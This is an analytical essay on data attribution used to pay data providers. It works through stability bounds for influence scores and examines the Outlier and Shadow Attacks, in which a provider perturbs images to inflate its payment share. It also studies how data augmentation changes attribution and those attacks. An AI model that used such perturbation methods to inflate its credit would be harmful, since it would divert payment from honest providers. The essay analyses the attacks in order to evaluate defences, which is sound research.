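The idea behind the proof is that a few new examples can't move the minimum far. Suppose the first round has $n$ examples and average loss $R$, and the second round adds $m$ more to give average loss $R'$. At the old minimum $\hat\theta$, the gradients of the old examples sum to zero, so only the new ones contribute to the gradient of $R'$:

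$$\nabla R'(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L(z_j,\hat\theta)$$

If no single gradient is longer than $G$, this vector is no longer than $mG/(n+m)$. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount $\mu>0$ in every direction. The gradient therefore grows at least as fast as $\mu$ times the distance from the new minimum $\hat\theta'$, which limits that distance:

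$$\|\hat\theta'-\hat\theta\|\le\frac{mG}{\mu(n+m)}$$

The influence score is a product of two gradients and an inverse Hessian. If the gradients and the Hessian vary smoothly with the parameters, a small parameter shift changes each of them only slightly. The new examples also enter the average that defines the Hessian, again with weight $m/(n+m)$. Strong convexity limits how much the inverse can magnify these changes. Each source of error is therefore proportional to $1/n$ when $m$ is fixed, and so is their sum.

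In the regression, the altered example's score fell from 1.5 on the first-round model to 1.23 on the second, a difference of 0.27. With 240 old examples instead of 24, the second score would be 1.47 and the difference 0.03. The bound is informative because the usual score omits the factor $1/n$. With that factor included, the scores would shrink as fast as their difference.

The result has two limits that matter for payment. First, small shifts in the scores can still change the ranking. If $n$ scores lie in a fixed range, neighbouring scores are typically about $1/n$ apart, so a shift of that size can reorder examples near the cut-off, though an example well above it should stay there. Second, $m/(n+m)$ doesn't shrink as the dataset grows if a developer always adds the same proportion of new data. In the standard experiment, at least 1,000 of the 11,000 second-round examples were new.

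Logistic regression is strongly convex when it includes a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, strong convexity fails because the curvature approaches zero as predictions become more confident. Neural networks are not strongly convex either, since their loss can have many minima and flat directions. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that when a network has more parameters than its data can determine, its Hessian has many eigenvalues at or near zero and so has no inverse. Of the five experimental settings, only logistic regression with influence functions could satisfy the theorem's conditions.

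The difference matters because a flexible network can memorise individual examples. In the regression, one example among 25 can't move the line enough to fit itself, so its error remains large after training. A large network might fit the altered photograph almost perfectly, which would shrink the photograph's loss and gradient before the developer computes any scores. If the 100 altered photographs share a feature that the network can learn, each would make the others easier to fit. The full version of TRAK may give the attacker some protection, because it averages over models trained on random subsets of the data, and those trained without the altered photograph should still fit it poorly.

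### How much the attack paid

For the neural networks, the evidence that the attack works is experimental. Wang and colleagues tested it on images and on the Shakespeare text and obtained inflation ratios from 185% to 644% (the abstract of the conference version gives the upper figure as 643%). The provider's share therefore grew to between nearly two and more than six times its original size. The Shadow Attack, which requires the provider to know much more, reached at most 456%.

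Wang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to find out how much of this depends on searching for a damaging perturbation. On CIFAR-10, noise raised the provider's share from 0.0095 to 0.0125, an inflation ratio of about 132%. Some of that rise could come from variation between training runs. But noise also makes a photograph slightly unusual, so we would expect a small gain if unusual examples get more credit. A provider with a grainy camera might get the same advantage unintentionally. The lowest ratio for the Outlier Attack in any setting was still well above the ratio for noise on CIFAR-10.

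This result could be consistent with Ghorbani and Zou's finding that noise lowered the average Data Shapley value of dog and fish photographs. The two studies used different attribution methods and measured different things. The average includes negative scores, whereas the compensation share counts only examples above the cut-off for payment. Noise could therefore lower the average and still push more examples above the cut-off.

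Data Shapley is also the method that the gradient argument explains least, because Data Shapley uses no gradients. A model might learn something from a difficult but correctly labelled example that it doesn't learn from the others, so that example might improve performance more than a redundant one. This could plausibly give the example a higher value, but high loss alone doesn't imply that it will. High loss doesn't guarantee success with other scores either. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a model's prediction, failed to raise memorization scores.

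### Changing the set-up

Wang and colleagues varied several features of the experiments for both attacks, including the size of the dataset. A provider with 100 examples has less effect on a larger dataset, but that also makes the first-round model a better guide to the second. If $k$ stays fixed, a larger dataset puts the cut-off further out in the tail, where extra spread increases the share more. In the normal-distribution example, 20% more spread would multiply the share by about five with 110,000 training examples, compared with 2.7 with 11,000.

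The Outlier Attack has the clearest advantage against attribution scores that use the training gradient at its full length. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026), a study of influence functions for language models, instead scales gradients to unit length so that outliers don't dominate. A high loss then doesn't automatically raise an example's score, although a perturbation could still change the gradient's direction.

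Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the model. Such an attacker can use the parameters to compute which changes raise the loss fastest, instead of searching for them through queries. This case applies to developers who publish their models.

Another variation paid providers only for validation examples that the model classified correctly. There is little reason to expect this rule to stop the attack, because it removes some validation examples from the calculation but doesn't change how the training examples rank for those that remain. In two-class logistic regression, the model's uncertainty about a validation example multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect their order.

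The last check used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10. With more classes, fewer training photographs resemble any particular validation photograph, and the competition for paid places changes. But Tiny ImageNet is still a small academic dataset, so results on it are limited evidence of how the attack would work on a model trained on billions of images.

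### Is an inflated score wrong?

A defender of attribution could accept these results and still deny that the scores are at fault. An influence score is meant to predict the effect of removing an example. If the developer removes an altered example, retrains, and sees the validation loss rise as much as predicted, the score is correct. The mistake would be paying for influence as though it were usefulness.

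This defence succeeds in the regression. The altered example's score predicts that removing it would raise the loss on $v$ by $1.23/25$, or 0.049, and retraining without it raises the loss by 0.056. The altered example is more than twice as influential as the original. But the combined loss on $v$ and $w$ is slightly higher with the altered example than with the original, so the developer would be paying for a model that is no better.

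Small changes to real photographs can also have large effects on a retrained model. Koh and Liang altered training images for a classifier of dogs and fish so slightly that the stored 8-bit images stayed the same, but the changes in the network's internal features were large. The training set had 1,800 images, and they retrained only the top layer of the network. They attacked each test image separately. Changing one training image flipped the prediction for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, and changing ten flipped all but one. Images that the model was already unsure about were especially effective targets.

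These perturbations were designed to do harm, but they show that an image can affect the retrained model far more than its appearance suggests. Koh and Liang expected such attacks to become harder with more training data. Their experiment therefore supports the defender more strongly for small models on fixed features than for large networks trained from scratch.

Other evidence suggests that the scores themselves give too much weight to loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". These networks classified every test zero as an airplane, whereas networks trained without the zeros misclassified 47.5% of them, close to chance, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible. But influence functions ranked photographs of frogs as the most influential training examples for a test zero. The networks had learned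 the training zeros so well that the losses on them were often several orders of magnitude smaller than those on the photographs. When Hammoudeh and Lowd divided each gradient by its length, the five highest-ranked examples were consistently zeros.

This doesn't prove that the original scores were wrong about single examples. With 149 other zeros in the data, removing one may change almost nothing, so a low score for it could be accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have real effects on a model, but they argue that the estimators exaggerate those effects, a criticism they repeat in the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). In a further test on unaltered photographs, they removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Removing the groups ranked highest with normalised gradients did at least as much damage as removing those ranked highest by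 the standard methods. Gradient length, the quantity that the Outlier Attack increases most directly, was therefore a poor guide to which groups of examples mattered most.

Rubinstein and Hopkins found underestimation, an error in the opposite direction that is largest for high-leverage examples. If a perturbation mainly raises leverage, its true effect could be larger than its inflated score suggests.

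Wang and colleagues report no retraining without the altered examples, so their experiments can't show how much of the inflation reflects real influence. Comparing models trained on the original and the altered examples, as for the Shadow Attack, would show whether the data became more useful. Measuring influence also requires models trained only on the other providers' data, and many models of each kind because training is random. If removing the altered examples had no more effect than removing the originals, the attribution method would be at fault. If it had more effect but the average validation loss was the same with either version, the scores would be right but the payment would be unearned. If the average loss was lower with the altered version, the provider would have improved its data. This is plausible because developers sometimes train on adversarial examples to make a model harder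 to fool, though a validation set of ordinary photographs might not show the benefit.

For payment, even the middle outcome would be a failure. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, argue that a payment mechanism creates incentives as well as measuring value, so a score that divides credit fairly among passive contributors can be unsafe once they respond to it. Contributors could also dispute the choice of measure. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) shows that the Data Shapley payout for most examples in its datasets changes substantially with the definition of performance, even when nobody alters any data.

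Basing payment on the sum of all scores, including negative ones, would remove the advantage that the Outlier Attack gets from the top-$k$ rule. In the regression, the scores for $v$ and $w$ add up to −0.03 for the original example and −0.15 for the altered one, so the alteration would reduce the payment. But this rule would bring back the many small, unreliable scores that the cut-off was meant to exclude, and would make the payment closer to the sum that the Shadow Attack maximises.

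## How data augmentation changes attribution when nobody is cheating

So far the developer has trained on each provider's files exactly as they arrived. Developers of image models usually crop, shift, rotate, flip or recolour the photographs first, because a photograph of a cat shifted by a few pixels still shows a cat, and a model trained on many such variations tends to do better on new photographs. This practice, called data augmentation, alters the gradients, the Hessian and the trained parameters, and so changes the scores of honest providers. It can also give high scores to pictures that no provider delivered.

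### Stored copies and fresh transformations

One way to augment is to transform the images before training starts and store the copies beside the originals. Suppose each of $n$ originals has $m$ stored versions $z_{i1},\dots,z_{im}$, the first of which is the untouched image. The training loss is

$$R_{\text{stored}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L(z_{ij},\theta)$$

The other way is to draw a new random transformation $T$ each time an image comes up in training, use the result once and discard it. Training then aims to minimise

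$$R_{\text{fresh}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E_T\big[L(Tz_i,\theta)\big]$$

where $\mathbb E_T$ is the average over all the transformations that the software might draw. No training run computes this average exactly, since each step uses a single draw per image.

If a provider withdraws an original, all its versions should go too. The effect follows from the same steps as the ordinary influence function. Add a small term $\epsilon\sum_j L(z_{ij},\theta)$ to the stored-copy loss, and the minimum moves by about $-\epsilon H_{\text{aug}}^{-1}\sum_j\nabla L(z_{ij},\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})$. Here $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ minimises the augmented loss and $H_{\text{aug}}$ is the Hessian of that loss. Each version has weight $1/(nm)$, so removing them all means setting $\epsilon=-1/(nm)$. The loss on a validation example $v$ then rises by about

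$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L(v,\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})^\top H_{\text{aug}}^{-1}\nabla L(z_{ij},\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=\frac1n\,\nabla L(v,\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})^\top H_{\text{aug}}^{-1}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L(z_{ij},\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})\Big)$$

The left side, which adds up the scores of the separate versions, equals the right side, which is the usual formula with an averaged gradient. The choice between a sum and an average is therefore only a matter of convention, as long as every original has the same number of versions. For fresh transformations, the average in brackets becomes $\mathbb E_T[\nabla L(Tz_i,\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})]$. A developer who trains with augmentation but gives the attribution software only the untouched originals uses the right parameters but the wrong gradients and Hessian.

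Actual pipelines can combine the two kinds of augmentation. One baseline in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) transforms real images once when it builds the dataset and again during training. It picks the images to copy at random with replacement, so some originals have several stored copies and others have none. If the number of picks equaled the number of originals, about 37% of the originals would get no copy and 26% would get two or more. An original with more copies has more weight in training, which is included in the sum of its versions' scores but not in their average.

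### A market with two versions of everything

This example again uses a model that predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, with loss $\frac12(\theta x-y)^2$. There are four original examples, each with one stored copy that keeps $y$ but may change the feature $x$. The validation example has $x=2$ and $y=-1$. The last three columns give the scores after training on all eight versions, and bold marks the winner under each scoring method if only one place is paid ($k=1$).

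| Original | $y$ | $x$, plain | $x$, copy | Score without augmentation | Plain version | Copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | **8.6** | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1.3 | −1 | **8** | 3.5 |
| D | 6.8 | 2 | 3 | −12.9 | −9.6 | −11.4 | −10.5 |

Training example A ranks first without augmentation. If the developer averages each example's scores over its plain and augmented versions, B ranks first because both its versions get the same score, and A drops to third because its augmented copy has zero gradient. If the developer ranks each version separately, the top spot goes to C's augmented copy, which the model treats very differently from C's plain version.

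B's copy is identical to its original, as it would be if a developer mirrored a symmetrical picture, but B's score still falls from 5.6 to 4. Most of the drop comes from the Hessian, which rises from 4.5 to 6 because the copies have larger features on average. The parameter barely changes, from 1.03 to 1.

Retraining gives the actual effects. Removing both versions of B raises the loss on the validation example by 1.28. Removing only the plain version raises it by 0.56, because the identical copy is still there. Removing both versions raises the loss by 1.00 for A and 1.46 for C, so C is the most useful of the four, although the averaged score ranks it second. The average undervalues C because its copy has high leverage (one third). In a dataset of thousands of examples, this error would usually be much smaller.

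In a large market, it matters a great deal whether an original's versions get similar scores. Suppose that all versions have normally distributed scores with mean zero and the same spread, that the originals with the top 0.9% of average scores earn payment, and that most originals have two versions that score alike. An original whose two versions score independently would earn payment only about a twentieth as often as the rest, because a very high score for one version would usually be averaged with a much lower score for the other.

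Letting each version compete separately removes that disadvantage. The unusual original can expect as many paid places as the others, and it is almost twice as likely to win at least one, because versions with similar scores tend to win places together. Copying everything once doesn't help the typical provider, because twice as many versions then compete for the same $k$ places. An original's chances improve relative to the others if it has more copies than they do, or if a copy happens to score well where the plain image scores badly, as with C.

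### Who gets paid for a copy

Wang and colleagues use stored copies and credit the original when an augmented version of it ranks among the top $k$. This seems fair, since the provider supplied the material and the developer only cropped it. But they don't specify whether the provider is paid once or twice when both the original and its copy reach the top $k$.

With $k=4$ in the small market, the paid versions are C's copy, A's plain version and both versions of B. Paying for every version gives B half the money. Paying each original once would leave one of the four places empty, so the shares would not add up to 100% unless the developer divided by the number of places filled. The developer could instead fill the place with the next original on the list, but here that would be D, which does harm. Paying once also favours originals whose versions' scores differ, since they more often win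 at least one place.

A score for whole sets of examples would treat the pair differently. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set by how much removing it would increase the model's uncertainty about a query. For single examples this agrees with classical influence scores, but for sets it favours diversity. A lightly cropped copy resolves nearly the same uncertainty as its original, so there would be little reason to select both. The developer would still need a rule for dividing a set's score among providers.

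The credit-back rule also requires each copy to have one parent, as crops and rotations do. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, so each copy has two parents, and the developer could split the credit by the blending weights. An image from a generative model may have no identifiable parent, because the generator learned from the whole dataset.

With fresh transformations, there is usually no stored copy to score. The developer can score the plain image, which may rarely have come up in training in exactly that form, or draw a new set of transformations and average their gradients. Evidence from Cohen and Giryes (2022), in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, favours the average. They wanted to tell whether an image had been in a model's training data, and used

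$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\mathbb E_T\big[\nabla L(Tz,\hat\theta)\big]$$

as a self-influence score for models trained with random crops and flips. In ResNet-18 networks trained on 25,000 images without augmentation, the training images had ordinary self-influence scores in a narrow band near zero. Augmentation during training widened the band, and averaging the gradient over transformations narrowed it again. Part of the spread in the plain scores therefore came from scoring a version that training had seldom used.

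### Augmented examples on CIFAR-10

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020), in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*, compared the influence of plain and augmented examples. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of augmentation at a time: classical (flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes), Mixup, or images from a GAN, a network trained to generate realistic images. They varied the probability of using an augmented image instead of the plain one, and computed influence scores at probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. For each of these networks, they measured the influence of 50,000 plain and 50,000 augmented examples on 200 test images and on adversarially altered versions of those images.

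Augmented examples had larger positive and negative influence scores than plain ones for every type and probability of augmentation. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues explain this by repetition. The network saw the plain photographs many times during training, so it fitted them closely and their gradients shrank. Random transformations rarely repeat, so the augmented pictures were largely new to the network. Augmented examples also had higher losses and larger gradients after training, which supports this explanation.

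The set-up makes the contrast starker. For classical augmentation and Mixup, one fixed copy of each photograph was scored, but training used that copy in only one of every 200 augmented draws and made a fresh one otherwise. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data. At an augmentation probability of 0.5, each plain photograph came up about 100 times and its scored copy 0.5 times on average, so about 60% of the scored copies never came up. Even at a probability of 0.9, each plain photograph came up about 20 times and its scored copy about 0.9 times. The GAN pictures came from a pool of 200 per photograph, so they seldom repeated either.

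The study therefore mostly compares images the network trained on repeatedly with images it hardly trained on. For an unused image, the influence function still estimates what would happen if the developer gave that image a little weight. But this isn't a contribution the image has already made, and a provider could hardly claim payment for it. The results fit those of Cohen and Giryes, who saw the scores of plain images spread out when training used mainly transformed ones. In both cases, the scores spread widely for the versions that training rarely used, whether plain or transformed.

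Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that augmented data has more influence on the model. A wider spread of scores can be an advantage under the top-$k$ rule, but it doesn't show that augmented examples help more on average. Their claims about the direction of influence are also unreliable. They interpret negative scores as harmful, and conclude from a shift towards negative scores that Mixup examples hurt predictions on adversarial images, but under the paper's formula negative scores mark helpful examples. Reversing the sign doesn't change the width of the distribution.

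An earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Robustness in Data Augmentation* (2020), found that GAN-generated images had more influence on adversarial test images than on real ones, and took this to mean that the networks relied on the generated images when making mistakes. A simpler explanation is that misclassified images usually have large gradients. The test image's gradient multiplies every influence score, so ordinary training photographs would also appear more influential. The journal version, *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), moved to ResNet-18 and tested more kinds of augmentation, but its main text omits the influence analysis.

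The usual doubts about influence functions on deep networks apply to ResNet-50 too. Scores can also change with training settings, including the augmentation probability. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that influence functions use only the final model and ignore how an example affected the updates during training. This is a particular problem for fresh transformations, because a crop that appeared once in the first epoch would get the same score as an identical crop that appeared once in the last, though their effects on the final network could differ considerably. Without retraining, the CIFAR-10 comparison can't show how closely the wide scores match real effects.

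### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its training loss already averages over random draws of noise. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) include random transformations in the same average. They average each training image's gradient over transformations, as in the derivation above, but leave the image whose origin they want to explain untransformed, because they want to explain that image as it appeared. Cohen and Giryes's formula has the same asymmetry.

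The Hessian leaves another choice. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe two ways to approximate it. In one, every transformed image contributes its own term. In the other, which they use for compatibility with earlier TRAK-style software, they average each image's gradients first and build the matrix from the averages, which saves storing a gradient for every transformation. If $g$ is the gradient of a randomly transformed image, then

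$$\mathbb E_T[gg^\top]=\mathbb E_T[g]\,\mathbb E_T[g]^\top+\operatorname{Cov}_T(g)$$

Averaging the gradients first drops the second term, which measures how much they differ across versions. This makes the matrix smaller, so the self-influence for a given gradient stays the same or rises. Two developers could therefore train the same model with the same augmentation and still pay providers differently if only one of them averages first.

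They used 250 random draws per image for CIFAR-10, each with its own transformation and noise. Averaging over draws reduces sampling error but not the error from the influence approximation. When they removed random halves of the training data and retrained, the loss on generated images rarely fell, whereas influence functions predicted that it would fall much more often. Some negative scores may therefore indicate harm that retraining would not confirm. Language models have a similar problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) computes the influence of training images directly on the function that guides denoising, without estimating changes in the network's weights.

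Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, use the same noise draws for every training image and every query. If each image had its own draws, some would rank higher only because of favourable noise. The same precaution makes sense for crops and rotations. If a developer compares one provider's photographs under mild crops with another's under severe ones, the ranking will partly reflect the difference in crops. Liu and colleagues also scale gradients to unit length in each layer, since gradients from very noisy images would otherwise dominate the total. A severely distorted copy could dominate an average over transformations in the same way.

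Unlike the averaged influence function, their score squares the result for each draw before averaging, so positive and negative effects can't cancel. This suits their purpose, which is to find the images whose removal would change the model's behaviour most, in either direction. But it would be a risky basis for payment. In the small market, squaring the scores of the two versions before averaging would rank D first by a wide margin, although D is the only original whose removal would improve the prediction.

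## Cropping and affine transformation tested against the two attacks

In a short appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether augmentation stops the two attacks. The developer collects images as before, including the manipulated ones, adds cropped and affinely transformed versions, and trains on all of them. Cropping removes part of an image's border, while an affine transformation rotates, shifts, scales or shears the whole image. Under the credit-back rule, any paid places that go to the transformed versions count for the original images.

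Cropping and affine transformation could plausibly weaken both attacks, which depend on small, carefully chosen changes to individual pixels. A rotation or shift moves those changes to other pixels while leaving the picture recognisable. If the perturbation no longer works after the move, the manipulated images should lose much of their advantage.

### Opposite results for logistic regression and ResNet-18

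Wang and colleagues ran both attacks in three of their five settings. Setting (a) is logistic regression on handwritten digits (MNIST), scored with influence functions. Setting (c) is a convolutional network on the same digits, and setting (d) is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, both scored with TRAK.

The table gives the manipulating provider's compensation share in settings (a) and (d). The last two columns divide each share by 0.91%, the proportion of the original images that the provider supplied (100 of 11,000).

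| Setting | Attack | Share without augmentation | Share with augmentation | Multiple of 0.91% without | Multiple of 0.91% with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Logistic regression | Shadow | 0.0477 | 0.0209 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| (a) Logistic regression | Outlier | 0.0631 | 0.0287 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| (d) ResNet-18 | Shadow | 0.0213 | 0.0747 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| (d) ResNet-18 | Outlier | 0.0176 | 0.0481 | 1.9 | 5.3 |

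For logistic regression, augmentation cut the manipulated share by more than half under both attacks. For ResNet-18, it multiplied the share by 3.5 under the Shadow Attack and by 2.7 under the Outlier Attack. The share barely changed for the convolutional network on MNIST.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacks remain effective with augmentation, which is hard to dispute because even the lowest share with augmentation is more than twice the provider's proportion of the data. They also conclude that augmentation has no clear trend, which is a fair description of the three settings together but could suggest that augmentation matters little. It removed roughly two thirds of the share above 0.91% in setting (a), but made that excess about five times as large in setting (d). A developer who added augmentation to a ResNet-18 as a defence would have paid the manipulating provider far more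 than one who did nothing.

The multiples in the table are not inflation ratios, which require the unmanipulated images' share under the same training procedure. Without augmentation, that share was 0.98% in setting (a) and 0.95% in setting (d), so 0.91% is a decent substitute there. Augmentation could change the unmanipulated share too, because it changes everyone's scores, but it would be surprising if it raised the share of 100 ordinary photographs to anywhere near 7%.

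One of the ratios for setting (d) also looks wrong. Wang and colleagues report 217.3% for the Shadow Attack without augmentation, but 0.0213 divided by 0.0095 is 224%. Dividing by 0.0098, the unmanipulated share from setting (a), gives 217.3%, so this may be a copying error. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

### Three things change at once

The table does not isolate the difference between simple and deep models, because no two of its three settings differ in only one respect. The attribution method also changes between settings (a) and (c), and the data changes between (c) and (d).

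Each setting used an attribution method that suits its model. In the benchmark reported in *dattri* (2024), the software library that Wang and colleagues used to compute their scores, influence functions did well on linear models and TRAK was generally best elsewhere. But pairing each model with a different method makes it impossible to tell whether augmentation helped in setting (a) because the model was linear or because the scores came from influence functions. Wang and colleagues varied the attribution method in a separate check, but that doesn't show how each method responds to augmentation.

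### More images competing for the same places

Stored copies make the training set larger, and size alone can affect the attacks. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of training examples while keeping $k$ at 100, the inflation ratios changed.

Exact duplicates show one way this happens. Kuchnik and Smith (2018), in *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling*, point out that an "augmentation" that leaves an image unchanged doubles its weight in training. If the developer duplicates every image, all the weights double, so the average training loss, its minimum and the influence scores stay the same. The payments can still change, because with $k=100$ and one duplicate per original, they go to only 50 originals and their duplicates. The cut-off moves from the top 0.9% of originals to the top 0.45%, which favours any group whose scores are unusually spread out.

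A rough estimate of how large this effect could be assumes that all scores follow normal distributions with mean zero and that the manipulated images' scores differ only in having a larger spread. Under these assumptions, the 2.13% share for the Shadow Attack on ResNet-18 without augmentation corresponds to a spread about 17% larger than that of the other scores. One duplicate of every image would raise the share to about 2.5%, and nine duplicates to about 3.7%. The actual share with augmentation was 7.47%.

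For the Shadow Attack on logistic regression, the same calculation starts from just over 40% more spread and predicts that one duplicate of every image would raise the share from 4.8% to 6.5%, but the actual share fell to 2.1%. These numbers are only a guide, because real scores aren't normally distributed and the Shadow Attack tries to raise scores as well as spread them out. Still, the effect of having more competitors looks too small to explain the rise in setting (d), and it is in the wrong direction in setting (a).

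Larger training sets can also give a neural network more opportunity to fit everything, including the manipulated images. If the developer keeps the number of passes through the data fixed, doubling the images doubles the number of updates to the model.

### Whether the perturbation survives a shift

The copies are not exact duplicates. For example, suppose an image is a single row of six pixels and the model is linear with weights $(1,-1,1,-1,1,-1)$. An attacker who wants to raise the model's output, and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, adds $\epsilon$ times the weights, which raises the output by $6\epsilon$. Shifting the image one pixel to the right and filling the gap with zero turns the perturbation into $\epsilon(0,1,-1,1,-1,1)$, which lowers the output by $5\epsilon$. A shift to the left also lowers it by $5\epsilon$. Averaged over the three positions, the perturbation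 lowers the output by $4\epsilon/3$.

A shift gives less protection against a coarser pattern. With the weights $(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1)$ and a matching perturbation, the effect is $6\epsilon$ in the original position and $3\epsilon$ after a shift in either direction, which averages $4\epsilon$ over the three positions.

The effect of a shift also depends on the model. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so it can detect a pattern in its new position. For example, if a filter subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour and the network keeps only the strongest response along the row, the response to the fine pattern is $2\epsilon$ in all three positions. A one-pixel shift that ruins the perturbation for the linear model therefore doesn't change this response.

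This could be why augmentation worked against the attacks on logistic regression and failed against those on ResNet-18. It doesn't explain the result for the convolutional network on MNIST as well, because the share barely changed there. It also doesn't explain why augmentation would make an attack more profitable, since a perturbation that survives intact in every copy only keeps its existing advantage.

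Another problem with this account of logistic regression is that the credit-back rule doesn't require a manipulated image to do well in every version. The plain version is still in the training set with its perturbation intact, and it can win a place by itself. If the transformations destroy the perturbation's effect only in the copies, the normal-distribution calculation gives a share of about 3.7% with one copy per original, well above the 2.1% that Wang and colleagues found. With nine copies per original it gives about 2.2%, because the few manipulated plain images compete against many more images. Losing the effect in the copies could therefore explain the whole fall if there were many copies. If there were few, the plain images must have lost some of their advantage too.

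Cropping and affine transformation may also differ in how they affect fine perturbations. A crop that moves the image by whole pixels shifts a fine pattern without changing it. A rotation usually places the new pixels between the old ones, and the software fills them in by blending their neighbours. Halfway between a pixel raised by $\epsilon$ and one lowered by $\epsilon$, the two changes cancel, and no filter can then recover the pattern. Rotation might therefore weaken fine perturbations even for convolutional networks, while plain cropping might not.

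### A second chance at a paid place

When a manipulated image narrowly misses the top $k$, its copy may still enter it. Every unmanipulated image also has a copy, so the manipulating provider gains only if its copies rank higher than other providers' copies.

Some evidence suggests that they might. To save computation, Kuchnik and Smith augmented only part of a dataset and compared ways of choosing which images to transform. They trained logistic regressions on features from convolutional networks, using two-class versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a third image dataset, and tested them on shifted images. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% without augmentation and 99.6% when they transformed every training image. Transforming a random 5% gave 99.0% on average, and transforming the 5% chosen by their best selection rule gave 99.7%, so a small set of transformed copies was enough to get the full benefit.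 On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 96.3% without augmentation, 97.3% with all images transformed, 96.6% with a random 5% and 97.0% with the best selection rule.

The rules that worked well favoured images with high training loss or high self-influence, which are also the properties that the Outlier Attack is designed to give its images. If copies of hard images affect the model more than copies of easy ones, a manipulated image could benefit more from augmentation than an ordinary image does. The comparison slightly favours the selection rules, because Kuchnik and Smith tried several and report the best one for each case. They also had no manipulated images, and images that are naturally hard for a linear classifier may behave differently from ones that an attacker has made hard.

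Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues add some support from deep networks. They sampled 1,000 random points at a fixed small distance from each image and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Predictions were noticeably more stable around plain training images than around augmented ones. An augmented copy of a manipulated photograph therefore sits in a region where predictions are less stable, and may keep a high loss and a large gradient. The same is true of augmented copies of unmanipulated photographs, so this result again leaves open whether the manipulated ones gain more.

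### How well each model can fit the transformed images

Another explanation starts from how well the model fits the plain images after training. It seems the most promising of the four because it can account for changes in both directions.

A logistic regression on raw pixels has one weight per pixel for each class. If the training digits come in many positions and angles, no single set of weights suits all of them, and the model becomes less sure of unaltered digits. An altered digit then stands out less, because the influence score for logistic regression includes as a factor the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. For example, suppose this probability is 1% for an unaltered digit and 20% for an altered one. Other things being equal, the altered digit's score is 20 times as large. If augmentation raises the probabilities to 10% and 25%, the altered digit's score is only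 2.5 times as large.

Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 can memorise even the altered photographs so well that the attacker loses much of what the perturbation gained. TRAK multiplies each score by one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and memorising a photograph shrinks this factor. Augmentation makes memorisation harder because the network has to fit many versions of each photograph, and it may struggle most with the altered ones. If the factor were 0.1% for an ordinary photograph and 0.2% for an altered one without augmentation, and 2% and 20% with it, the advantage it gives the altered photograph would grow from twofold to tenfold.

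These numbers are invented, but parts of the account have support. Cohen and Giryes found that augmentation spread out the self-influence scores of training images in ResNet-18 networks, as one would expect if those networks stopped fitting every image equally well. Handwritten digits are easy for a convolutional network with or without augmentation, so the small change in setting (c) isn't surprising.

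This explanation fits the three results after the fact, which is a weakness, but a developer could easily test it. If it is right, augmentation should lower the ratio of average loss on manipulated training images to average loss on honest ones in setting (a), leave it about the same in setting (c) and raise it in setting (d). If the ratio doesn't rise in setting (d), the explanation is probably wrong, at least for the Outlier Attack.

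Kuchnik and Smith also compared self-influence before and after augmentation with shifted images, and found rank correlations between 0.5 and 0.97. Most images that had little influence before still had little afterwards, but payment depends on the extreme top of the ranking. If the values were normally distributed, about three quarters of the top 0.9% would stay in that group at a rank correlation of 0.97, and only about 13% at 0.5. Self-influence isn't the same as influence on validation images, so these figures only show that a high rank correlation is compatible with large changes in who gets paid.

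### What the appendix leaves open

Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for cropping and affine transformation. They also don't say how much of the image a crop could remove or how far a rotation could turn it. The size of the rotation matters a lot for digits, because rotating a 6 by two degrees hardly changes it, but rotating it by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues do state that their rotations went up to two degrees and that they varied brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 25% in either direction.

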